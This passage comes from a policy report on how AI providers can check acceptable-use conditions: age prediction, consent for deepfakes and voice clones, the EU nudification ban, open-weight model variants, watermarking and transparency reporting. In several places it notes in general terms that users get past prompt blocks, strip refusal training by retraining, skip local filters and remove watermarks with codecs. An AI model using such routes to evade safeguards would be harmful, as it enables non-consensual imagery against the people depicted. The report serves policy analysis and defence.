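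An adult wrongly placed in the under-18 version can appeal through Persona, the verification company that Discord also tested, with a live selfie, a government ID or sometimes both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a birth date or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. In January, OpenAI promised that such users would "always have a fast, simple way" to correct the error. But on its current help page, OpenAI offers this route to adults whose accounts have moved out of the adult version and tells others to check whether verification is available to them.

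The help page says that age prediction isn't perfect but gives no error rate. The best public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarised in March 2026. At times, the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that rate would put some 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since then. In March 2026 it also postponed its planned erotic chats indefinitely, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems, so misclassified minors would not have had access to them.

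Age detection also misclassifies some adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults placed in the teen version, some of whom saw the correction process as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI hasn't said how common these errors are.

Appeals fix only the cases where the system mistakes an adult for a minor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (an invented figure). It would misplace 12 minors and 45 adults. All 45 adults could appeal and return to the adult version, but the 12 minors have no reason to appeal, so they would stay in the adult version unless a later prediction identified them as minors.

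This is a good reason to set the threshold so that the system misses fewer minors, even if it flags more adults. A flagged adult keeps a working account and can usually correct the mistake. But each appeal sends an image of the adult's face or an identity document to an outside company, which risks a breach like Discord's.

### What the customer does with the answer

Identity checks can establish facts about the user that are already true when the request arrives, such as age, employer or professional licence, but not what the user will do afterwards. Two conditions in the policies, on professional review and on telling people that they are talking to an AI, depend almost entirely on what happens after the request.

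A provider could look up a doctor's licence in a public register, much as Anthropic looks up a testing firm's accreditation. But a customer needs more than a doctor on staff to comply with Anthropic's policy. If the customer's product recommends a treatment, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches the patient. That review can only happen after the model generates the recommendation, so no check at the point of generation can confirm that it took place.

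The customer's software could report each approval back to the provider, but a click doesn't show that anyone read the text. A doctor who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. A provider that received the timings could question that pace, but it still couldn't tell whether a doctor had read carefully or just waited before clicking.

Providers often can't tell whether the rule applies. Anthropic exempts general information, internal drafts, and help understanding advice a professional has already given. The same model-written paragraph about adjusting a drug dose may need a doctor's review if it goes to a patient as advice, but not if it goes into an internal research summary.

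OpenAI has made its version of the rule somewhat easier to enforce by changing whom it covers. It used to prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. That wording could be read to cover a person asking about their own rash. The policy in force since 20 November 2026 applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. These are often businesses with a contract and a public product, so OpenAI can ask them who reviews the advice, though it still has to take their answer largely on trust.

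The disclosure rule is easier to check, though only once the product is running. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each session or somewhere in the product's interface. Anthropic can display this notice itself in its own app. When another company builds the chatbot, the notice may appear in a banner that never passes through Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic's staff can open the product as customers and look for it.

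The provider sometimes has a clue before that, because developers usually send the model standing instructions along with each user's message. If a developer instructs the model to pose as a human nurse and never admit to being an AI, the provider can refuse the request. The provider gets no such clue from an app that merely leaves out the notice.

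## What does the law require, and what about models no provider controls?

A provider writes its own acceptable-use policy and can drop a consent condition whenever it likes, but providers that serve the European Union can no longer do so for intimate images of real people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added systems that make such images without consent to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that the EU bans outright. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

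### What the European ban covers

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". A companion ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent.

Most of this definition comes from the GDPR, but its last few words require more than a general permission. A woman who lets a company use her likeness in advertisements hasn't consented to a nude picture, and if she approves one nude picture, she hasn't approved the next. An "allowed" entry in a consent registry would probably not be specific enough, but a live check for a single picture might be.

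The European Union's ban covers only credible depictions of the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts or explicit sexual activity, according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles. The setting doesn't have to be believable, so a realistic nude of the colleague on the moon would count, but a cartoon of her would not. The ban doesn't cover pictures of people in bikinis or the birthday video, and it wouldn't cover many of the images that caused the outcry over Grok.

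Unlike Minnesota's law, the ban allows uses such as the surgeon's picture of a breast reconstruction, if the patient consents. People can also change the background of an existing nude photograph, as long as the edit exposes nothing more.

### Must a provider verify consent?

The legal requirements depend on what the provider built the system to do. Offering a system whose purpose is to make intimate images without consent is illegal in the EU, even if the provider adds filters.

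A general image generator is illegal only if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. Even then, it is illegal only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent the images and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

None of this requires the provider of a general-purpose generator to find out who consented, because the provider can refuse to generate any realistic sexual image of a real person. Several providers' policies already prohibit such images. The safeguards suggested in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse.

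A provider that wants to allow such images of consenting adults has more to do. The recitals call for the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" where a system is intended for this kind of material. This presumably means tools for making intimate images of people who agree, since the literal wording, material "falling under this prohibition", would describe systems that are illegal anyway. A ticked box would hardly count as reliable collection. The provider would need evidence from the depicted person, probably including her face, and would have to handle it in line with the GDPR.

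The law is less clear about how well the safeguards must work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the images, while the recitals accept measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. In the earlier example, filters that stopped 98% of 5,000 abusive requests still missed 100. That might count as a sufficient reduction, but the victims could reasonably deny that it was reliable prevention. The recitals also say that the measures must work "demonstrably", so a provider that has never measured how well its filters work is in a weak position.

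Providers must also expect users to try to bypass safeguards. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a German guide to the ban, Köver (2026) cites OpenAI's and Google's blocks on sexual prompts as existing safeguards that users can get past. A bypass doesn't automatically make a generator illegal, but the provider has to respond once it knows about the gap.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final.

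### Users, fines and enforcement

The ban also covers "deployers", the AI Act's term for those who use a system, but only if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who gets such an image by accident doesn't break the rule, nor does someone who uses a badly protected generator to make holiday posters.

Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights group, that private individuals are now also forbidden to make such images. That is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who uses AI at home to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image may therefore fall outside this law, though national criminal law may still apply.

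The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million. A small nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business unless the authorities also took its product off the market.

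National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large platforms, so it covers most of the big chatbots. National authorities generally handle small apps that run on someone else's model. In Germany that authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

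The AI Act also applies to providers based outside the EU, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. This matters for American companies with European offices and customers, but less for an anonymous website with neither. Shultz and colleagues find that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites.

### Britain and the United States

The law in England and Wales puts the duty on the person who makes the image. It is an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of an adult, or to request one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. This applies even to someone who makes the image at home and never shows it to anyone. The law also gives an honest user a reason to want a consent check, because a record of the person's approval would support the user's claim to have believed they consented.

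The British government's Crime and Policing Bill also targeted tools designed to make such images. An investigator can apply a rule about a tool's design by examining the tool, without having to establish whether the person in a particular picture consented.

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of 2025, makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic synthetic ones. Generating such an image is not itself an offence under the Act. Consent to making an image doesn't count as consent to publishing it. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. According to Shultz and colleagues, the UK has since also enacted a 48-hour rule, while the EU has set no fixed deadline.

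These laws ask different people to know whether the woman consented, and at different times.

| Rule | Who has to know whether she consented | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU, provider that blocks all such images | Nobody | Never |
| EU, provider that allows them with consent | The provider | Before generation |
| EU, professional user | The user | Before generation |
| England and Wales, making or requesting an image | The person who makes or requests it | Before it exists |
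| US, publishing an image | The person who publishes it | Before publication |
| US, removing an image | The platform, which learns from her request | After publication |

The American removal rule relies on the woman's own complaint, which is good evidence that she did not consent but may come after strangers have copied the image. The European rule for providers can prevent the image from being generated, mostly by making her consent irrelevant.

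### Why a licence can't be checked on the user's machine

The European duties on providers work best when a company runs the generator and sees each request. Suppose the man instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer. The model's licence may forbid him to depict anyone without consent, and he may have clicked to accept it. But the developer never receives the photograph, the prompt or the picture, so it can't refuse the request, and it has no account to monitor or close.

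His acceptance of the licence is an even weaker self-attestation than a ticked box on Sora. OpenAI had an account for each user who ticked the box, while the developer of a downloaded model may not know his name. The developer could sue him for breaking the licence, but only if it learned of the image and traced it to him.

Developers can build safeguards into a model before they release it, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer then controls those safeguards. A filter on a provider's server works because the user can't reach it, but someone running the model locally can choose not to run the filter. They can also skip software that looks up a consent registry or asks the depicted person for a live check.

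Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the model's own parameters, but anyone who has those parameters can weaken or reverse the refusals with further training. A developer can also leave sexual images out of the training data, so that the model never learns to make them well. This probably protects best against casual misuse, although a user can teach the model what it is missing. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, conclude that all such measures have limited effect because people can so easily retrain a model locally. They also doubt the effectiveness of watermarks, which a user may be able to remove after downloading the model.

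A developer also can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it. With a hosted generator, the company can fix a flaw for every user the same day it finds it.

### What "Deepfakes on Demand" counted

Hawkins and colleagues studied what people do with this freedom by looking at model variants shared on two sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. A variant is a version of a model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Many are small add-on files that let an existing image model generate one new thing, such as a specific person's face.

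The researchers collected every variant on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Almost 2,400 appeared in December 2024. Creators applied the tag loosely, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers also examined variants of two popular families of open-weight models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both sites. They excluded variants with very few downloads and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to imitate an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted roughly 1,880 of them and Hugging Face just under 200.

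These figures don't show how many sexual images people made. A downloaded variant might produce thousands of pictures or none, and some would be harmless, such as an actor in a spacesuit. Of the roughly 2,080 variants, only 257, or about 12%, also had names that pointed to sexual content. On Civitai, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer carried "nude". The true share of sexual variants is probably higher, because the site banned sexual depictions of real people and creators therefore had a reason to avoid such words. The researchers chose not to generate images, so they couldn't test what the variants would produce.

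The count also leaves out variants that people never shared publicly. Some creators said they needed as few as 20 pictures of a person to make one, and online tutorials advertised training times of about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Many people, quite possibly including the colleague, have put that many pictures of themselves online.

The evidence on consent is much less ambiguous. In the descriptions they examined, Hawkins and colleagues found no reference to the depicted person's consent.

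### The hosts' consent rules

Hugging Face's policy at the time prohibited content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", so the variants that depicted real people appear to have broken it. The researchers suspected that the company mostly acted when somebody complained.

Civitai banned sexual or suggestive portrayals of real people and let them request removal, but its rule dealt mainly with the pictures visible on the site. A model variant that could make indecent pictures could stay if its sample pictures were decent.

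The hosts could enforce a rule when they tried. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no variants designed to make such images. It had also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. A rule about minors is easier to apply because the host doesn't need to know whether anyone consented.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before they accept a variant of a real person. Checking at upload would be much more efficient than checking at generation. The "Celebrity" variants had an average of about 430 downloads each, so one check at upload would have covered about 430 users and every picture they made. The depicted person could confirm her consent with a live check, as she would for a single video. She would be agreeing to far more, though, because nobody can limit what people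 make with the file afterwards. A host might therefore reasonably refuse variants of private people even if they consent.

In May 2025 Civitai went further and banned all content depicting real people. It said payment companies considered such content high-risk and that it needed to meet their terms. The ban also applied to people who consented to being depicted, such as performers who had made AI clones of themselves.

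The ban removed the main public source of these variants, but some moved to other sites. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 variants previously on Civitai, equal to about a seventh of the 2024 count. Measuring the ban's effect would require counting downloads across all the sites before and after it, because a variant that few people find on a new site does less harm than one with a thousand users.

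### The European ban and open models

The AI Act usually exempts open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from its bans. Alexandersson explains that someone who adapts a permitted model to undress people and offers the result as a finished tool can therefore break the law. He finds it much less clear whether sharing the weights alone breaks the law, since the ban refers to AI "systems" and a file of parameters does nothing until someone runs it with other software.

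The original developer's position depends largely on the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification". The developer risks being held responsible if the model makes the forbidden images as soon as someone installs it. If it makes them only after extensive retraining, whoever retrained it should be responsible. Many cases will fall in between. For example, a user can add a ready-made file with very little effort, but the file may contain someone else's substantial technical work. A court or the final guidelines will have to settle whether adding such a file counts as a significant modification by the user.

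AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, warned before the law passed that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse free research and leave the market to a few large companies. According to Köver, the rules take account of this by treating a deliberately modified model, such as one with its safeguards removed, as a new system for which the person who modified it is liable. Under the recitals, regulators should also consider how a developer released a model when deciding which corrections are reasonable.

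This is a fair way to assign blame, because a developer can't supervise what strangers do on their own computers. It is less effective at stopping abuse, because the developer is usually an identifiable company, while the person who modifies the model may be anonymous. One user had uploaded 975 of Civitai's "Celebrity" variants, so finding a few prolific uploaders could help, but almost half of the uploaders had shared only one variant.

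### Hosts, app stores, search engines and payment firms

Most people who want to make a fake nude from a photograph use a website or app that someone else has built, perhaps on an open-weight model that no provider controls. These businesses depend on app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain name registrars. Shultz and colleagues want those companies to have a legal duty to check whom they serve. The researchers also propose liability for "failure to prevent" abuse, modelled on British law.

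| Point of control | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site | Remove variants, ban uploaders, require evidence of consent | Files that users already have or share privately |
| App store | Reject or remove apps | Websites and desktop software |
| Search engine | Stop listing a tool or the pages that advertise it | People who already know the address |
| Payment firm | Cut off a site's income | Free downloads and payments by other means |
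| Web host or domain registrar | Take a site offline | A copy that reopens under another name elsewhere |

Most of these companies can act without knowing whether the person depicted consented. An app store can reject a tool solely because its advertisement promises to undress anyone. General image generators are harder to police, since an app store can't remove every program that could be misused.

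On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. The Commission says app stores are often the main way users reach these apps. So far these are only requests for information under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not findings that anyone broke it.

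Search engines could do more with little effort. In their study of the European Parliament, Shultz and colleagues found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. For 26 members, search results still included records from domains that had gone offline, for instance because authorities had seized them. The researchers therefore recommend that search engines automatically remove all results from a domain once authorities seize it.

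Payment firms have the most leverage over businesses that charge, as Civitai's change of policy shows, but little over the volunteers who make the variants. Civitai's users had tipped the creators of "Celebrity" variants only about $1,500 in total, so tips were hardly the creators' motive. Payment firms are also not accountable to anyone in particular for what they exclude. A law with a definition and a right of appeal is a better basis for a ban than a card company's view of its own risk, even when the result is the same.

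### Does the abuse just move elsewhere?

One objection to all these measures is that rules for large providers only move abuse to places without rules. Some evidence supports this. Variants moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, and adults moved from restricted pornography sites to unrestricted ones. A person with a downloaded model can also avoid the controls of every company in the table.

But ease of access affects how many people try. Open-weight image models had been freely available for more than three years when X added an editing button to other people's photographs, and Grok's total image output then rose about fourteenfold. Most people who used the button could already have used another tool, but evidently many hadn't bothered. Hawkins and colleagues saw a similar effect among creators of model variants. The number of new "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came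 out, and the researchers attribute the growth mainly to cheaper and easier training.

According to Köver, visitors to today's nudification sites only need to sign up with an email address and upload an ordinary portrait, and the first few pictures are free. Even children can use these sites. Few of those children would install a model and train it on a classmate's face, so closing the sites would protect some of their classmates.

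The benefit depends on which users give up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people would use an undressing button if their usual app had one. Of these, 900 would make one picture each out of curiosity or spite, and 100 would make ten each. If the button disappears and only the determined 100 find another tool, the number of users falls by 90%, but the number of pictures falls only from 1,900 to 1,000. This spares the people who would have been victims of the other 900 pictures, but does nothing for the victims of the 100 users who continue.

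So the objection holds for determined abusers but not for most others. It would become stronger if running a model at home became as easy as using an app. The difference in effort is already shrinking because people can use ready-made variants instead of training their own. Removing those variants from the large sharing sites is one of the few ways to keep it from disappearing.

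## How should an acceptable-use policy be written if many conditions cannot be checked?

Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, a company that runs its own generator sees every request, so it can decide what to check for each rule in its acceptable-use policy. Companies rarely disclose these decisions in their policies. For example, OpenAI's service terms require express consent for every reproduced likeness, but a customer can't tell from the wording whether anyone will check.

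For each use condition, a provider can ask what evidence would prove it, who holds that evidence, how much a check would intrude on honest users' privacy, how often it would wrongly refuse them, and how much harm an undetected breach would do. Depending on the answers, the provider can verify the condition before output, ban the whole class of output, allow it on self-attestation and penalize breaches afterwards, or drop the condition.

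### Weighing a check against a breach

In the earlier example, 1,000,000 users want to animate a photograph of someone they know, and 50,000 of them don't have that person's consent. Suppose the provider requires a live check, in which the depicted person approves the video on camera. In this invented scenario, the check stops 45,000 of the 50,000, but 30% of the users who do have consent give up because they can't get the other person to complete it.

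| Treatment | Breaches stopped | Honest users lost | Honest users lost per breach stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Few | Few | Unknown |
| Live check | 45,000 | 285,000 | 6.3 |
| Ban | 50,000 | 950,000 | 19 |

The live check is worth having if the average breach does more harm than the loss of about six videos by honest users. A ban is much harder to justify, because the live check already stops most breaches. Replacing the check with a ban would stop another 5,000 breaches but turn away another 665,000 honest users, or 133 for each breach stopped. That loss is too high for birthday videos, but it may well be justified for realistic sexual images, since a single breach can do lasting damage.

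The calculation leaves out privacy, which counts against the live check if the provider keeps images of people's faces. It also ignores users who switch to another generator. Switching reduces the benefit of the check, but it also reduces the loss to honest users who switch.

Verification works best when someone can supply the evidence quickly and a breach would be serious. Voice cloning meets both conditions, because a speaker can read a sentence aloud in seconds and a fraudster can do a lot of harm with a convincing clone. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites official figures showing that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Many of those scams probably involved no cloned voice, so the total doesn't measure losses from cloning alone.

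Self-attestation is enough when a breach is likely to be discovered and the provider or a court can remedy it. It may be enough for OpenAI's rule against commercial use of ChatGPT's spoken output, because an advertisement that breaks the rule is public and the harm is mostly financial.

A provider should drop a condition that protects hardly anyone. OpenAI could stop requiring consent for crude cartoons, which would make its service terms consistent with its usage policies. Rules against harassment would still cover cruel cartoons.

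The hardest case is a clip that looks harmless but could do severe harm, such as the one in which the colleague calmly announces that she is leaving her husband. No filter can pick out such a clip, but the provider can recognise realistic video of a real person and require a live check for all of it.

### Tracing an output back to its maker

Self-attestation deters people only if the provider can later connect an output to an account. The simplest way to do this is to log the account, the time, the request and a fingerprint for each output. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a simplified version of the picture or sound. If the colleague sends in a clip, the provider calculates its fingerprint and looks for a match in the log.

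Small edits barely change a fingerprint, and a user can't strip it from the file because it is stored in the provider's log. Heavier edits can prevent a match, and two different files occasionally produce the same fingerprint. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends that people review possible matches. This would be expensive for every post on a social network, but a provider could manage it for individual complaints.

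The provider must also keep the log long enough to cover the delay before a complaint. If it deletes entries after 30 days and the colleague first sees the clip after three months, the log won't help her. Keeping entries longer helps victims, but a breach would then expose more about ordinary users.

Signed provenance data travels with the file. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the generator attaches a signed manifest that records which tool made the file and how it has been edited. Any later change to the manifest breaks the signature. But people can accidentally remove the whole manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes.

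A watermark is a pattern of changes that an encoder makes to the picture or sound itself. The changes are too small for people to notice, but a matching decoder can find them. OpenAI added SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, partly because a watermark can survive a screenshot. A watermark holds less information than a manifest, often just an identification number. Young and colleagues recommend linking the two, so that someone can use the number to retrieve a stored copy of a lost manifest.

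California's AI Transparency Act calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues argue that sophisticated users can remove even the best invisible watermarks, and cite researchers who did so almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

Many speech watermarks survive ordinary distortions such as time stretching, but according to *CRAW* (2026), existing methods that add the mark after generation "fail almost completely" under denoisers and neural codecs. A neural codec compresses a recording and rebuilds it, and the rebuilt version can sound the same without containing the watermark. Since denoisers and codecs have ordinary uses, an honest user could remove a watermark by accident.

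*CRAW* proposes a more robust watermark. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that training a watermark against two efficient codecs also helped it survive codecs not used in training. These research results are promising, but each watermark needs to be tested separately.

### Do the marks survive, and do penalties deter?

Use of these watermarks is growing quickly. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* reports that more than 100 billion images and videos had been watermarked by May 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now use a detector that covers output from Google and partners including OpenAI.

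Social networks are supposed to read such marks and label the posts, but they often don't. In October 2025, Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reported that five networks had labelled 169 of 516 AI-generated posts. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on a test of more than 200 new items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

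The labelling failures are avoidable. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the news standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Detectors also make mistakes. In August, Indicator found public detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

Wrongly detecting a watermark is more dangerous for an accused user than missing one. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. A provider should confirm a match in its own log before banning anyone over a watermark. It also shouldn't treat a missing watermark as proof of innocence. OpenAI's detector rightly gives no verdict when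 it finds no signal.

Even a perfect watermark wouldn't show whether the colleague had consented. It could show her husband that the clip is synthetic and help her find out which company to complain to. That company could then delete a clone of her voice or stop further videos.

She has to find out about the clip before she can do any of this. A provider can notify people who have enrolled or completed a live check, because it can ask them for a contact address, but it has no way to reach anyone else.

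There is little evidence on how well account bans deter people. The clearest support comes from the British children who said a ban might discourage them. A ban also comes too late for the first victims. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice made with ElevenLabs. According to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*, ElevenLabs banned the account responsible and then added a list of "no-go" voices. The list probably did more than the ban to prevent a repeat, because it applied to every user.

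### A policy for a voice-cloning service

Suppose a small company lets users upload a minute of speech and then type anything for the cloned voice to say. Users pay by card, which makes most accounts traceable. The first clause of the company's acceptable-use policy covers people who clone their own voices.

> You may clone your own voice. You must read a new sentence aloud, live, and the recording must match your sample.

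Verification is easy here because the user has the evidence and wants the service. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a similar check, Voice CAPTCHA, which compares the voice sample with a live reading of a newly generated script. Good synthetic speech could still pass this check. For people who have lost their voices, the company's staff would review old recordings along with supporting evidence, such as a letter from a speech therapist.

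Another user wants a colleague's voice for a series of training videos, and the colleague has agreed.

> You may clone another living person's voice only if that person reads our consent statement aloud, live. The statement names you, the permitted use and an end date. The speaker can hear every clip and delete the clone at any time.

The company runs the same voice match on the colleague, stores the permitted use, and compares each new script with that use. It accepts a script about fire exits but rejects one asking the accounts department for an urgent transfer. Software will misjudge some scripts, and the colleague may have agreed under pressure. An impostor who passed the match with synthetic speech would also get control of the clone, as Sora's impostors did.

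The company could adopt a rule from ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, which treats an attempted violation as a violation. It could then ban someone who repeatedly fails the voice match, each time with a different stranger's voice. A single failure shouldn't count as an attempted violation, because people submitting their own voices sometimes fail too.

Satire needs a different treatment, since hardly any politician will read a consent statement for a comedian.

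> You may not clone a public figure's voice without that person's live consent, even for satire. You may write satire for our stock voices or your own voice, if listeners would not mistake it for a real recording.

In practice this bans clones of politicians and drops the consent condition for satire that doesn't imitate them realistically. The company could instead allow clones for satire only, but it would then have to judge whether each clip was satire. Even a clip that is obviously a joke on a comedy programme can sound genuine once someone forwards it without the introduction.

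The live match already blocks most attempts to clone a politician's voice. A list like ElevenLabs' adds a second check for people with so many public recordings that an impostor could easily fake the match, but it probably wouldn't include a village mayor. An impressionist could also clone his own imitation of the president, and the live match would accept it because the voice is his.

The clause may prohibit satire that the law allows. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices, exempts satire and parody, although the exemption is narrower than the one it replaced, according to Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act*. A satirist can still hire an actor, so the loss seems acceptable for a small company that can't review every joke.

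The last clause is for a user who wants to hear her late grandmother read a bedtime story.

> You may clone the voice of a close relative who has died, but only for private listening in our app. You must send us a record of the death. We rely on your word that you are a close relative of the person who died, that the voice is theirs and that they would not have objected.

Some companies refuse to clone the voices of people who have died. In *Thoughts on cloning voices of the deceased*, Mason explains why Descript, the company he founded, refuses. An estate can give legal permission, but that doesn't settle whether the person would have wanted it, and he fears that judging individual cases would lead to a world where "anything goes". Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025) adds that an avatar attributes words to someone who can't approve them.

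People clearly want such tools, though. *Governing ghostbots*, by Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, cites a count of 78 million photographs animated with a tool from the genealogy company MyHeritage that makes the people in old pictures smile and blink. A grandchild who listens to a story at home does little obvious harm, even if the grandmother might have disliked the idea.

The law gives some reason to keep the use private. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes a Louisiana law that lets people block commercial use of their identity for fifty years after death. In Tennessee, this right can last indefinitely if commercial use continues.

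The worst gap in this clause is that a user could exploit it to avoid getting a living person's consent. If the company accepted a user's word that the speaker was dead, he could declare a colleague dead. The record of death makes this harder, but it doesn't show whose voice is on the recording. A user could submit his grandmother's death certificate with his colleague's voice messages. Keeping the clips inside the app limits the damage, although he could still record them with another phone. A company that can't afford to review these requests carefully should refuse them, as Descript does.

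### What a provider should publish

To judge a policy like this, outsiders need to know more than its clauses, including which conditions the company checks, how often the checks fail, what happens on appeal and how the product performs in outside tests. The table's figures for the voice service are invented.

| Subject | What the voice service could publish | What larger providers publish |
|---|---|---|
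| Conditions checked | "We check the speaker's live consent. We do not check whether you are related to someone who has died." | ElevenLabs lists its safeguards, but not which types of clone require Voice CAPTCHA |
| Error rates | The check refused 3% of genuine speakers and accepted 10% of synthetic ones | OpenAI claimed that its tools could trace Sora videos "with high accuracy", without a figure |
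| Appeals | 400 bans for cloning without consent, 60 appeals, 9 bans reversed | Anthropic gives totals for all its rules together |
| Outside tests | The date, the version tested, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded | Consumer Reports and Reuters published their own tests |

Anthropic's totals are useful but hard to interpret. Its *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals between January and June 2026. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

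Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The totals also mix very different cases, so a reader can't tell how many bans involved someone's likeness. For example, Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban.

Appeals don't give an error rate either, because only about 3.5 users appealed for every 100 bans. The 42,000 reversals are the mistakes that Anthropic has acknowledged. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the total would be about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably in between. Anthropic could narrow this down by having staff review 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If 10% were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points.

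More detailed reporting is possible. Anthropic already breaks down its reports of child abuse material by how it found the material, with 12,614 from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers moderation, enforcement and complaints, including both automated detection and reports from users, though only for certain features of its Claude chatbot. A provider could count consent complaints in the same way and publish how many it upheld.

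### Would honesty invite abuse?

A policy that disclosed which conditions nobody checks would also tell abusers, and some would take advantage. People do look for the easiest option. In one survey, more than half of the British children said they had chosen a service because its age check was weak or missing.

But people who want to misuse the tool can discover that consent isn't checked without the provider's help. Anyone who ticks a consent box and immediately receives a cloned voice knows that nobody checked. Honest customers, regulators and the colleague whose voice could be cloned are more likely to be misled, because they may believe that the rule protects her. If they know that it doesn't, they can press for a better check or be more careful with recordings of her voice.

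The provider can still keep some details private. Outsiders need the error rates of a voice match, but not its exact threshold or the full list of blocked voices. Young and colleagues also warn that attackers can use a public watermark detector to test their attempts to remove watermarks, and recommend extra safeguards before a company makes one public.

If the provider writes only "We do not check this," it might encourage a curious user to break the condition. The provider could add that it logs every clip under the user's account and will close the account if a complaint proves justified. That gives the user a reason not to break the condition, as long as the provider does both.

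### Can small companies and people without documents comply?

Large companies can afford strict checks more easily. A check that costs £30,000 to set up costs £30 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers and £0.03 for one with a million. The large company can also pay staff to handle appeals and unusual cases. A law that required one particular vendor or method could push small competitors out of the market.

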